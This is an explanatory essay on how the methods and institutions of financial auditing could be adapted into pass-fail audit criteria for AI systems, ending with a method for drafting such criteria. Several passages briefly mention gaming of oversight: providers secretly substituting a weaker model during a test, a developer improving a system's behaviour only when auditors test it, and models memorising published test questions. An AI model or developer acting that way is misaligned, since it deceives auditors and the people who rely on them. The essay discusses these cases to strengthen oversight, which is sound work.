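# Pass-fail audit criteria for AI systems and the institutions of independent assurance

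## What an audit is and how financial auditing works

An audit is an examination of evidence by a qualified party to establish whether an organisation's claims are true or whether it meets stated requirements. The best-known kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Since the late 2010s, a small field of researchers, non-profits and specialist firms has tried to do something similar for artificial intelligence. An outside auditor might examine whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men, or whether a developer protects its models against theft as it promises to. In a pass-fail audit, the auditor assesses each requirement, called a criterion, separately and finds it either met or not met. The purpose of an audit is assurance, meaning the justified confidence that an independent examination gives to people who cannot check for themselves.

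Hardly anyone outside an AI company can check its claims about its systems. A hospital that wants to license a diagnostic model sees a demonstration, a price and whatever the developer has chosen to publish. An insurer or a regulator may see little more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that published material rarely covers the exact test conditions, whether the results carry over to other uses, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They argue that more openness would help only up to a point, because some of the details are trade secrets, some would help an attacker get round the safeguards, and many take an expert to interpret.

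Outsiders also have grounds to doubt the developer's own report. The company that decides whether a system is safe enough to release also earns money from releasing it, and Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Because of this doubt, some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, and a developer that spends heavily on safety has to compete with one that makes the same claims but spends less, since customers can't tell the two apart. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the remedy. That is a reason to be more careful with their proposals than with their diagnosis, which anybody can test by trying to find out how a developer examined its latest model.

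### The three parties

An audit is an attempt to have a system or practice examined by someone with both access to the facts, which outside critics usually lack, and credibility, which the developer lacks. Accountants have a settled description of how the parties should relate to each other. *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes an assurance engagement as having three separate parties: a responsible party, a practitioner and the intended users of the report. In AI auditing, the responsible party is called the auditee, which is the organisation whose system or practices are being examined, and the practitioner is called the auditor. The intended users are whoever relies on the result.

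The intended users often have no part in the contract. ICAEW recognises an engagement as assurance only if at least one intended user is someone other than the responsible party, so a report written only for the developer's own managers does not qualify, however thorough it is. Practitioners may work for users they cannot name, but ICAEW asks that they at least be able to identify a typical one, such as an investor. Otherwise they may be unable to judge whether the criteria are suitable.

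That condition is harder to meet for AI than for accounts. An underwriter pricing a policy on a hiring tool wants to know how often the tool goes wrong and what each failure costs, while a rejected applicant wants to know whether it was fair to people like her. Criteria that serve the underwriter may be useless to the applicant, so anyone who writes criteria has to decide early whose questions the audit is meant to answer.

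### Examinations that are not audits

People use the word "audit" loosely in this field. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) found it applied to everything from newspaper investigations to a company's own tests before launch. The paper, written at BABL AI, a firm that performs audits, defines its own term, "criterion audit", as an independent outside evaluation against public criteria drawn from a law or a standard. This definition excludes four related activities.

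A model evaluation measures something, such as how often a chatbot gives false medical advice. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training. An audit can draw on both. If an evaluation finds that 3 per cent of answers were wrong, an auditor still asks whether that rate is acceptable, whether the company reported it honestly, and whether the version tested is the version on sale.

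A risk assessment usually produces a ranked list of things that could go wrong, which can be any length. Lam and colleagues argue that an audit, by contrast, has to reach an outcome, because the people relying on it need something to act on. An auditor may also check whether the company carried out a risk assessment and did it properly.

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on subjects other than past accounts, describes an internal audit function as part of the organisation itself, with both checking and advisory work. This work may be very useful to managers, but it does little to reassure a sceptical outsider. Lam and colleagues also count an outside contractor's work as internal if there are no strong safeguards against conflicts of interest, so hiring another firm doesn't by itself make the work an audit.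 The IAASB also separates consulting from assurance, so a pre-audit adviser, a firm that helps a client prepare for an audit, should not then audit that client.

Outsiders can also test a system without the company's cooperation. Journalists and campaigners have exposed real faults this way, and public embarrassment can help get them fixed. But outside testers cannot inspect internal records or unreleased systems. Lam and colleagues value this work but do not call it an audit, because their definition requires formal access to the system.

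### One audit of accounts, from start to finish

When a furniture maker with shares listed in the United States closes its books for the year, its managers prepare the financial statements, which set out what the company owns and owes, what it earned and where the cash went. They follow accounting rules that determine, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of US listed companies. Under one of these, *AS 1000*, management is responsible for the statements and the auditor is responsible for expressing an opinion on them. The auditor must be independent of the company in fact and in appearance, and has an obligation to protect investors that goes beyond any relationship with the managers.

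Auditors cannot check every transaction, so they begin with a plan. The PCAOB's *AS 2101* calls for an overall strategy and an audit plan, which covers how the auditor will look for and respond to risks of material misstatement, the subject of *AS 2110*. At the furniture maker, for example, managers trying to meet a sales target might record an order as revenue before the furniture has shipped. When the auditor judges a risk to be high, the auditor needs more persuasive evidence.

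The plan also needs a materiality level, which is how wrong the accounts can be before the error matters. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes its test from the US Supreme Court: a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. The auditor has to turn that test into a specific sum of money, say $75,000 for the furniture maker. The auditor then sets a lower limit for each account, called the tolerable misstatement, because errors that are too small to matter on their own can add up to a material total. For the money that customers owe, this limit might be $50,000.

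Even a modest payment may matter to an investor if it goes to a director's brother, because of the conflict of interest. The auditor should set a separate, lower materiality level for accounts where small amounts could matter in this way. But the PCAOB concedes that it is not ordinarily practical to design tests for errors that are material only for qualitative reasons, and many of the harms people fear from AI are material only for such reasons.

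Next come the company's controls, the routines by which it tries to prevent or catch its own mistakes. The furniture maker might require a manager to approve every credit note. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* splits the test of a control in two. Would the rule catch errors if competent people followed it? And did they follow it, for the whole period on which the auditor wants to rely? The standard also ranks the ways of finding out, from weakest to strongest:

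1. asking staff,
2. watching them work,
3. inspecting the documents,
4. performing the control again oneself.

Asking people whether a control works is never enough to establish that it does. The auditor also may not infer that it works because no errors have turned up, since a company can avoid errors by luck.

An auditor who finds the controls weak, or prefers not to rely on them, tests the figures themselves more heavily. For significant risks, which include any risk of fraud, the auditor has to test the figures directly, however strong the controls are. The auditor should also vary the tests from year to year, making some visits unannounced and testing some items that would normally be too small to check, so that the company cannot prepare for them.

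Most of this testing relies on samples. The customers' debts at the furniture maker come to $1 million, spread over 1,000 invoices. The auditor pulls every twentieth invoice, 50 in all, and finds that together they overstate the debts by $3,000. That looks trivial. But the sample is one twentieth of the invoices, so the auditor divides by that fraction:

$$\frac{\$3{,}000}{50/1{,}000} = \$60{,}000$$

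The projected error is now above the $50,000 limit, so the auditor cannot accept the account as it stands. If the projection were $10,000, the auditor could be reasonably comfortable. A projection just under $50,000 would still be a concern, because a sample can by chance have a lower error rate than the rest of the account. The sample and the limit come from separate illustrations in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*.

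When auditors sample a control, they measure how often it fails rather than an amount of money. An auditor who plans to rely heavily on the approval rule for credit notes might tolerate a failure rate of 5 per cent or less, while one who has other evidence might accept 10 per cent or more. Auditors can tolerate some failures because a missing signature is only a warning sign, and the credit note itself may still be correct.

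However large a sample of a company's recorded debts is, it cannot include a debt that the company never recorded. To find unpaid bills missing from the books, the PCAOB suggests starting from another source, such as the payments the company made after the end of the year. An AI auditor who samples a developer's own incident log has the same problem, because the sample cannot include incidents that the developer never logged.

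### The four opinions

At the end the auditor publishes an opinion on the statements taken as a whole, in one of four forms.

Every company wants the unqualified opinion, meaning one without reservations. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the auditor may give it when the audit followed the board's standards and the auditor concluded that the statements are fair "in all material respects", so small errors can remain. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers the other three forms of opinion and includes model wording for each.

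A qualified opinion means that the statements are fair except for a problem the auditor names. The problem may be a breach of the accounting rules, as when a company leaves certain lease obligations off its balance sheet. It may also be missing evidence. In one of the model reports, the auditor could not get audited accounts for a foreign business in which the company had invested. The board requires the opinion to include the word "except" or "exception" and does not allow "subject to", which it considers neither clear nor forceful enough.

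The auditor gives an adverse opinion when breaches of accounting rules are so serious that the financial statements as a whole are not fair. The standard example is a company that values its property by appraisal instead of cost and leaves out taxes that will fall due later. The auditor chooses between a qualified and an adverse opinion by judgment, not by formula, weighing the size of the error, its importance to the business and how many parts of the accounts it affects.

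A disclaimer is an auditor's refusal to give an opinion because there is too little evidence. In the model report, the auditor disclaims because the company never counted its stock and the records for its older property no longer exist. An auditor should ordinarily disclaim when the client has imposed restrictions that significantly limit the work. An auditor who has found material breaches may not disclaim to avoid reporting them. Auditors who do disclaim also may not soften the disclaimer by vouching for a few items separately.

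The National Law Review, covering changes to the auditor's report in 2017, called the opinion "traditional pass/fail". That is a reasonable description for an investor glancing at the first paragraph, since an unqualified opinion is a pass and any other opinion signals a problem. But the auditor reaches that opinion through many judgements about risk, materiality and evidence. A disclaimer, which means the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion, also has no obvious place in a scheme where each criterion is either met or not met, so someone has to decide how to treat criteria the auditor could not assess.

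### How sure the auditor has to be

The auditor of a listed company must obtain reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. An unqualified opinion therefore doesn't guarantee that the financial statements are free of material misstatement. The auditor obtains reasonable assurance by reducing audit risk, the chance of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated statements, to an appropriately low level.

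Outside the audit of accounts, the IAASB also allows a weaker form called limited assurance, in which the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. Reasonable assurance leads to a positive opinion, for example that the company's figures comply with the criteria. With limited assurance, the practitioner reports only whether they found anything, in the work performed, to suggest that the figures are materially wrong. A casual reader will miss how much weaker this second conclusion is. The IAASB sets a low minimum for limited assurance, which should raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential".

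### Rules for accounts and rules for auditors

The furniture maker's audit involves two sets of rules, which discussions of AI auditing tend to conflate. Accounting standards govern what the company's managers put in the statements. In the United States these are Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP). Many other countries use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which come from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Auditing standards govern how the auditor checks the statements. The PCAOB sets them for US listed companies, and the IAASB writes international ones.

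Lam and colleagues credit IFRS to the IAASB, confusing it with the IASB. The IAASB's terms of reference cover standards for audits, reviews, other assurance work, related services and quality management, but not accounting standards. Practitioners use the IAASB's standards in more than 130 jurisdictions. Lam and colleagues also expand GAAS as generally accepted "accounting" standards, though it usually stands for generally accepted auditing standards.

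The slip doesn't harm Lam and colleagues' framework, but the distinction matters for anyone who wants to copy financial auditing. A list of requirements for AI systems is the counterpart of GAAP. A developer can learn from it what to do, but it doesn't specify how many records an auditor should open, what to do if the developer refuses an interview, or how sure to be before signing. The field also needs a counterpart to the auditing standards, and Lam and colleagues found no consensus on how auditors of algorithms should work. *ISAE 3000* is a general starting point because it covers assurance on almost any subject, but it was not written with machine learning in mind.

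### ForHumanity's four steps

ForHumanity, a non-profit that Ryan Carrier founded in 2016, has made the most sustained attempt to apply the whole system of financial auditing to AI. It first wrote about independent audits of AI systems in 2017 and has since drafted criteria with more than 1,500 contributors. *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation* (Carrier, 2019) proposed following the model of GAAP, a common set of accounting rules that regulators later made compulsory, with outside auditors to check compliance. It defined "auditable" as binary. If ForHumanity could not turn a principle into a rule with a yes-or-no answer, it would leave the principle out of the audit or require only that the company disclose what it does.

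ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) sets out the method in four steps:

1. Learn how the rules and standards of financial audit reduce risk and turn opaque company processes into something the public can trust and compare.
2. Identify the risks that AI systems pose to people, and develop rules to treat them.
3. Draft audit criteria that are binary, that a company can implement, and that answer the risks from step two.
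4. Build the surrounding institutions, so that trained and independent auditors apply the criteria under outside oversight.

ForHumanity wants governments to approve the criteria and make the audits mandatory. Its case relies heavily on precedent, and *Independent Audit of AI systems*, its summary of the programme, cites a record of more than fifty years in financial accounting and reporting. Carrier himself granted that Enron and WorldCom happened under that system, so the record can be read in more than one way. Steps one and three are also in tension, because ForHumanity follows the institutions of financial auditing more closely than its method. A financial auditor uses judgement about materiality to reach a single opinion on the whole set of accounts, whereas ForHumanity wants a yes or no on every criterion.

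The following sections test the four steps in this order, beginning with how much of financial auditing can be applied to AI.

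## Which parts of financial auditing carry over to AI

ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems* lists what the auditor, the company and the public each get from a financial audit, then repeats the list almost word for word, with "numbers and financial accounts" replaced by "AI audit criteria". The benefits depend on how the parties deal with each other and have little to do with money. The rules are public, and neither the auditor nor the company controls them. The examination happens every year in much the same way. An auditor is liable for certifying compliance that the company hasn't proved.

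The essay's test case is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. ForHumanity blames the failure on this loss of independence, which it believes Congress has since corrected, and contrasts Enron with the "99.99%" of audits that pass without incident. The essay gives no source for that figure, and the inference is weak anyway, because an audit that passes without incident may have missed a fraud that nobody has exposed.

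Brundage and colleagues, who also take finance as a model, conclude that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. ForHumanity partly agrees, writing that fraud "will ALWAYS defeat a transparent system" and that the system should therefore serve companies that want to comply. An audit in such a system can help honest developers prove their honesty but offers much less protection against dishonest ones.

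Lam and colleagues focus more narrowly on borrowing the auditor's working methods. They would train AI auditors in the existing standards on evidence, risks of misstatement and quality control. They also prefer what they call indirect verification, in which the company runs its own tests and the auditor checks whether it did so properly. The alternative is direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests. Indirect verification costs less when a company has hundreds of algorithms, and an auditor who didn't run the tests has no reason to defend them. But they acknowledge that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping.

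Some supporters of the comparison drop parts of it without saying so. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) use the example of finance to argue for compulsory audits of a system's data, model and deployment. They imagine an insurer whose customers in some districts complain about high premiums. The auditor submits test applications, confirms the pattern and traces it to data from a time when more young drivers lived in those districts. The auditor then plans the remedy and introduces new controls at the insurer, and later audits check for compliance. If the same auditor carried out those later audits, she would be auditing her own work, as Andersen did at Enron.

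### The eight parts

None of the eight main parts of financial auditing has a complete counterpart for AI, though most have the beginnings of one.

| Part of financial auditing | Nearest counterpart for AI | State |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules | Laws, ISO standards, ForHumanity's criteria | Partial: no set has wide acceptance |
| Statement by management | System cards, safety frameworks, signed declarations of conformity | Partial: developers largely choose the content |
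| Records | Technical documentation, system logs, records of computing use | Partial: often incomplete |
| Internal controls | Sign-off before release, limits on access, monitoring of use | Partial: outsiders seldom test them |
| Materiality | Thresholds that each developer or auditor picks | Missing |
| Reporting period | The version tested and the date of the test | Missing |
| Trained auditors | Courses, certificates, a new professional association | Partial: no required qualification |
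| Liability | The manufacturer's responsibility under EU product rules | Partial: unsettled for auditors |

There are many rules for AI systems, but Lam and colleagues found that no set of audit criteria had been widely adopted. The field has not agreed on what to examine, either. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* lists several candidates: a system's purpose and data, the way its developers built and tested it, or the organisation itself, measured against a management standard such as ISO 42001. In accounting, a recognised body settles such questions, and it need not be part of the government. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) gives the example of Japan, where a private board writes the accounting standards.

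Publishing audit criteria is riskier for AI than for financial accounts. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model may learn the answers to a published test, because developers retrain their models on recent public text. The criteria can still be public if the auditor keeps the test questions secret, much as a financial auditor doesn't announce which invoices she will check.

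A company needs its ledger to run the business, even if no one audits it. AI developers have less reason to keep equivalent records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often see documenting data and training as time-consuming and optional, so auditors find gaps in the documents and logs. The EU's AI Act includes requirements to keep technical documentation and logs for systems it classes as high-risk.

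Most developers have internal controls. Brundage and colleagues treat a developer's safety and security measures as the counterpart of financial controls, and want auditors to judge whether they work. They write that outside assessors currently concentrate on what models can do and rarely look at safeguards or at how the company makes decisions. Lam and colleagues' criteria for hiring tools come closer to a test of controls. They require the company to name someone accountable for the risk of bias, define that person's duties and prove that the person carried them out. The last requirement matches the financial auditor's check on whether staff followed a control in practice.

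AI auditors mostly learn on the job, according to Lam and colleagues. ForHumanity offers courses and an examination, and IAPP's *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry* describes a body that hopes to eventually investigate members who ignore its standards. Inspectors without common training reach different answers. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which food-safety inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent.

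Liability depends on several of the other parts. A court deciding whether an auditor was careless will want to compare the work with normal professional practice. AI auditing has no settled practice, so Lam and colleagues worry that auditors cannot tell when they might be liable for false assurance. This lack of settled practice could also make it hard for an injured user to win a case.

### What takes the place of the financial statement

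Brundage and colleagues suggest that the system card could serve as the equivalent of the managers' financial statements. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, test results and risks. It is suited to auditing because an auditor can confirm or refute a test result. But system cards vary a great deal, often omit the methods and sometimes mention outside testers without naming them. Readers can't yet compare two system cards the way investors compare two companies' accounts, because system cards don't follow shared rules as accounts do.

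Another candidate is a published safety framework, a company's policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. An auditor can check whether the company followed the policy, but the company wrote it. Manheim and colleagues object that under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a finding of high risk did not stop a system, because the company could add safeguards until it could argue that the risk had fallen below a threshold it had set itself. They add that nobody would accept a business setting its own standards for its financial records.

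The signed claim of compliance comes from product law. Verma and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act calls for a signed declaration of conformity before a high-risk system goes on sale. According to Brundage and colleagues, a manufacturer making such a declaration for an ordinary product in the EU tests it against agreed standards, keeps the technical file and accepts legal responsibility if it turns out to be unsafe. For riskier products, an accredited outside body reviews the design and runs its own tests.

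The declaration resembles a financial statement in its legal force, and the system card resembles one in its detail. If a developer signed its system card, and outside rules set what the card must cover, an auditor would have something close to a set of accounts. Without such rules, a developer can make claims so vague that they are bound to be true. Brundage and colleagues give the example "we thought about safety before deploying this system", and for this reason want auditors to apply outside standards as well as check the company's claims.

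An auditor can also do a direct assessment, which measures the system against the criteria without needing a statement from the company. But then no manager has signed a statement that could later prove false.

### Four differences, and the replies to them

#### No common unit

The furniture maker's auditor could add an error in the stock to an error in the customers' debts because both were in dollars. Nobody can say how many cases of bad medical advice from a chatbot equal the theft of one model, so an auditor can't set a materiality level for the whole company and divide it among the parts.

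If each criterion has its own threshold, the auditor doesn't have to add the results into a total. Raji and colleagues make a similar suggestion about scope: an auditor could ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. This works for one criterion at a time, but a reader who learns that a company failed two criteria out of a hundred still has to find out whether those failures were trivial or disastrous. Financial auditors use materiality to weigh how much errors matter, but here that weighing is left to the reader or to whoever chose the criteria.

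Reporting on companies' environmental and social conduct has the same difficulty. Although the US securities regulator had issued guidance, a 2012 study that Raji and colleagues cite found that some companies said nothing about climate change, some used stock phrases and others published emissions figures. Raji's team warn that certificates in this field can become "cheap talk" because nobody has defined precisely what the auditor is checking.

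#### No double entry

Under double-entry bookkeeping, a company records every transaction twice. When a furniture maker sells a table on credit, it records an increase in both its sales and the debts its customers owe. The two sides have to balance, and the customer also has a record, so the auditor can write to the customer to confirm the debt. An entry in an AI developer's incident log has no matching entry, so deleting it leaves no imbalance for an auditor to find.

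Auditors can build some cross-checks of this kind. Brundage and colleagues propose that developers open their records to auditors, including logs of computing use, which an auditor can compare with the amounts the developer declared. A large undisclosed training run might show up as a discrepancy. Complaints from users and letters from outside researchers can also serve as a second record.

Tax collection offers evidence that people behave differently when someone else also reports on them. Raji and colleagues report that people whose employers and banks send income details to the US tax authority are far more likely to comply than people who report their own income. Complaints are weaker evidence than these income records, although complaints about nursing homes did predict how well the homes would do at later inspections. People in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain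 about the state of their streets. If the same holds for AI, a log of complaints will understate the harm to some of the people most exposed to it.

#### Systems that change

A financial audit opinion covers a year that is already over, so it stays true of that year even after the accounts go out of date. But someone buying an AI system wants to know how it will behave next month. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Providers have even substituted a weaker model during a test, without telling the evaluators, because their servers were overloaded. New York City's law on hiring tools requires an audit less than a year old, but this only sets how often audits happen and doesn't create a closed period like a financial year.

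The usual reply is to audit things that change more slowly than the model, such as the company's procedure for testing updates. Manheim and colleagues call this auditing "the process, not just the product". The procedure will probably outlast many updates, so a finding about it stays useful for longer. Some faults are also easier to find this way, since an attacker who tampers with training data may leave no visible trace in the finished model. Brundage and colleagues propose occasional deep reviews of the company's governance, fresh reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automatic checks for whatever changes fastest.

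But evidence about process is indirect. A company can follow a sound procedure and still release a harmful system, and a job applicant rejected by an AI system gains little from learning that a committee reviewed it. Financial auditors also test the figures directly, so an auditor who looked only at an AI company's procedures would be copying half of their method.

#### Disagreement about what is safe

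GAAP tells accountants how to value a lease, even though they disagree about how it should be done. Computer scientists have several mathematical definitions of fairness, and Lam and colleagues list the dispute over them as one of the obstacles to writing audit criteria. The most capable models raise the same problem. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations differ on which capabilities are dangerous and how much risk is acceptable, and evaluators often don't state what counts as a pass.

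Manheim and colleagues reply that an auditor can establish the facts and leave the verdict to others. A firm with more debts than assets may be insolvent, they write, "but the audit was not failed". Similarly, an auditor could find out whether a developer trained its model on copyrighted books and let the courts decide whether that was lawful. This is a good answer for an audit that only describes, but in a pass-fail audit somebody has to set the criteria before an auditor can say whether a system meets them. Manheim and colleagues also depart from this position later, when they propose that standard-setters define tests a model must pass, with development or release halted otherwise.

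Accounting sets a more useful precedent by giving a recognised body the power to choose a convention and revise it when it works badly. The auditor can then report that a system meets the convention without claiming that the convention is right. Readers would need to understand the difference, and experience in finance suggests that many may not. Brundage and colleagues describe a lasting "expectations gap" between a public that thinks an audit rules out fraud and auditors who promise only reasonable assurance.

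### Thirteen audit systems compared

Finance is one audit system among many, and not a typical one. Raji and colleagues compared 13 programmes in the United States, of which ten are third-party audits. They cover company accounts, organic food, children's products, medical devices, telecoms equipment, greenhouse-gas reports, aviation whistleblowing, clinical trials, drugs already on sale and nursing homes. The other three are a company's checks on its own software, a scheme for environmental self-audits and a buyer's audit of its confectionery suppliers. The comparison looks at five features:

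- how the programme selects its targets and sets the scope,
- how independent the auditor is,
- what access and legal protection the auditor gets,
- what accreditation and standards apply to the auditor,
- what has to happen after the audit.

All 13 programmes give the auditor some access to information the public doesn't see, and nearly all have specific rules that limit the scope. In six of the ten third-party programmes, the company chooses and pays a private auditor, who must be accredited. Only two of those six, for company accounts and for California's greenhouse-gas reports, require auditors to rotate. Public agencies run the other four. In three of these, the agency acts only after a complaint or a sign of risk, while nursing homes get regular inspections. Auditors can recommend changes in 12 of the 13 programmes, but the comparison lists only four as having public disclosure. Company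 accounts are not among the four, although the paper mentions that anyone can look up the audit report on a listed company.

AI differs most from this pattern in auditors' lack of access to the systems, which Raji and colleagues consider the field's most serious weakness. They reject trade secrecy as an excuse for denying access, because every other programme has found a way to provide it while dealing with secrecy concerns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, tests face-recognition systems through a special interface, so companies don't have to hand over their models.

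Auditors with only partial access can be misled by what they are shown. One study in the survey found that labour inspections by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had missed major violations, in part because managers screened the documents and interviews beforehand. Another study, of 205 English hospitals, found that patients noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods. An AI developer that knows when auditors will test its system, and on what, could similarly improve the system's behaviour just for the test.

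Research is mixed on the value of detailed rules, which matters a great deal for pass-fail criteria. When Belgium moved towards more rule-based procedures for financial auditors, errors fell and auditors became more independent. Raji and colleagues also cite work showing that overly detailed standards encourage box-ticking and leave auditors less able to handle unusual cases. Manheim and colleagues cite other studies that favour broad principles over rules, but recommend a mixture of the two.

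The survey is a first attempt and, by its own account, uses selective evidence. It also examines each feature separately, though some may work only together. For example, deep access may achieve little if the auditor depends on the company's goodwill. The survey's most useful conclusion is that an "independent" audit may be no better than one the company does on itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and faces few consequences afterwards.

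### Aviation, nuclear power and medicine

A financial audit mainly protects people from losing money, whereas AI developers themselves say that their models may soon be able to cause direct harm on a large scale. Manheim and colleagues accept this claim and argue that if the risks resemble those of a nuclear reactor or an airliner, the precautions should too. Nuclear and aviation regulators examine an organisation's safety culture as well as its equipment, for example by asking staff how seriously their employer takes safety. Medicine adds a reason to watch the whole process, because nobody can tell whether a drug is safe and effective by looking at the pill. American drug inspectors also return regularly and publish their results.

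Brundage and colleagues draw on some of the same industries, and their most telling example is the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator had gradually let Boeing certify more of its own work, until the company was approving 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39 per cent of them reported undue pressure from managers, and 29 per cent feared the consequences of raising a safety concern. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing worked under an elaborate system of rules and approvals, so rules alone evidently don't make up for examiners who answer to the company they examine.

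Food safety relies on repeated checks. Farmers test raw milk, the dairy tests it again, and government inspectors take random samples along the way, so a later check may catch contamination that an earlier one missed. When this system failed in China in 2008, contaminated baby formula put thousands of infants in hospital, and buyers distrusted Chinese milk products for at least a decade, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues infer from this that AI developers have a common interest in catching one another's failures.

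Penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its own computers, is hard to fit into a pass-fail audit. Testers look for whatever the checklist left out, and combine small weaknesses into a serious attack. A successful break-in proves that the defences are inadequate, but a failed attempt proves little, since a better-funded attacker might have succeeded. Brundage and colleagues like the way testers and clients fix problems together over several rounds, which they contrast with one-off pass-fail exercises. Manheim and colleagues would allow the repairs but insist that the auditor report the original failure, because a company that waits for the auditor to find its dangerous faults has a wider problem that repairing any one of them won't fix.

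### A standing board for AI audit standards

Manheim and colleagues found that every industry they looked at has an independent body that maintains its standards year after year. They propose an AI Audit Standards Board to do the same for AI, mainly because AI products change quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and gained the ability to accept and generate images, so a standard written for the first version would have missed most of what the product could do by the end. A standing board could issue guidance as new questions came up, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes GAAP, does for US companies. It could also say which of the many competing standards are obsolete, which nobody now has the authority to do.

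The board would include developers, auditors, regulators and members of the public, among them people harmed by AI systems. It might develop three layers of audit: one that applies to every AI system, one that examines how the company governs itself, and one that depends on how the system is used. A model that designs dental implants would face stricter requirements than one that designs car parts, and a model that makes content for online games would face the lightest.

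The proposal leaves much unspecified, including who would pay for the board, how it would govern itself, and whether it would accredit auditors or only publish standards. The paper also offers no direct evidence that such boards reduce harm. It argues from their use in other industries, and it admits that companies in some of those industries have captured their regulators.

There is also some confusion about the board's job. Manheim and colleagues credit FASB with requiring auditors to report misrepresentation, although it sets rules only for accounts. The board they propose would both advise auditors on method and define tests for models to pass, two jobs that finance keeps separate. One board might manage both, but it would need different experts for each, and a developer with a seat on the board would influence both the requirements it must meet and how thoroughly auditors check them.

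## Writing a pass-fail requirement from a named risk

Whoever writes AI audit criteria, whether a standing board or a non-profit such as ForHumanity, has to turn a worry about some harm into a requirement that an auditor can mark met or not met. "AI should be fair" doesn't specify what an auditor should look for, and neither does listing "bias" in a risk register, because that doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

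### From the risk to the criterion

A drafter can turn a named risk into a pass-fail requirement in six steps. Lam and colleagues use the example of a hiring tool that shows recruiters its ranked applicants a page at a time to illustrate how bias can come from the layout of a screen. People on the first page are much more likely to get an interview than people further down.

1. Name the harm and the person who suffers it. A qualified applicant gets no interview because no recruiter ever reached her name.
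2. Trace how the harm comes about. The tool scores the applicants, the screen shows the top 25, and busy recruiters stop there. If women score very slightly lower on average, many of them may land on page two, and a tiny difference in score becomes a large difference in the chance of an interview.
3. Choose a control that would prevent the harm or reveal it. The company could shuffle applicants whose scores are nearly equal, or it could compare how often recruiters contact men and women.
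4. State the control as an obligation on a named party: "The head of recruitment shall compare the contact rates for men and women every three months."
5. Name the evidence that would prove it, here the log of comparisons and the contact records from which an auditor can repeat one.
6. Record which risk the criterion answers, for example "H4: applicants on later pages".

A drafter who skips the tracing and starts from "bias against women" will probably write a criterion about the scores. The tool could meet that criterion while the page break still caused the harm.

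Comparing contact rates reveals a problem but does not fix it. ForHumanity insists in its audit manual that it is never enough for a company only to identify a risk. The comparison therefore needs a second criterion that requires someone to act when the rates differ by more than a set amount.

Anybody can use the risk numbers to check the criteria against the risk list in both directions. If no criterion carries a risk's number, nobody has to act on that risk, and the drafter should either write a criterion or record why the risk is acceptable. A criterion without a number either addresses a risk that nobody wrote down or adds work for no benefit. The check can't find a risk that is missing from both the list and the criteria, and it shows only that a criterion is related to a risk, not that it is enough to address it.

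ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement* lists criteria for organisations that buy AI systems ("AAA" stands for AI, algorithmic and autonomous). It has columns for an identifier, a category, the criterion and the evidence, but none for the risk each criterion addresses, so readers have to guess from the heading why a criterion is there.

### Rules for drafting

The catalogue does offer a useful sentence pattern. A typical criterion begins with what the responsible people must consider and sometimes whom they must consult. It then names a party that "shall" do something and the record where that party must document it. One of the shortest requires top management to train the buying team in the organisation's procurement procedures and record completion in a training log, so an auditor can decide pass or fail by checking the log for the entry.

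Each criterion should contain one obligation. ForHumanity often breaks this rule. One criterion in its catalogue assigns top management 18 functions, from allocating a budget to resolving conflicts between teams. If management performs 17 of them, a strict auditor has to find the criterion not met, and a reader of that finding can't tell whether the company neglected one duty or all of them. A lenient auditor may pass the same company because it did nearly everything. Eighteen separate criteria would make the catalogue longer but leave auditors less room to disagree.

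The important words in a requirement need definitions. ForHumanity prints its defined terms in bold with capital letters. For example, "Relevant Legal Frameworks" means whatever laws apply where the system operates, so the same criterion works in several countries and still applies when the law changes. But someone still has to work out which laws apply, and lawyers may disagree.

An obligation also needs a date or a frequency. The training criterion has neither, so a company could pass by training its buyers the week before the audit, after they had bought the system.

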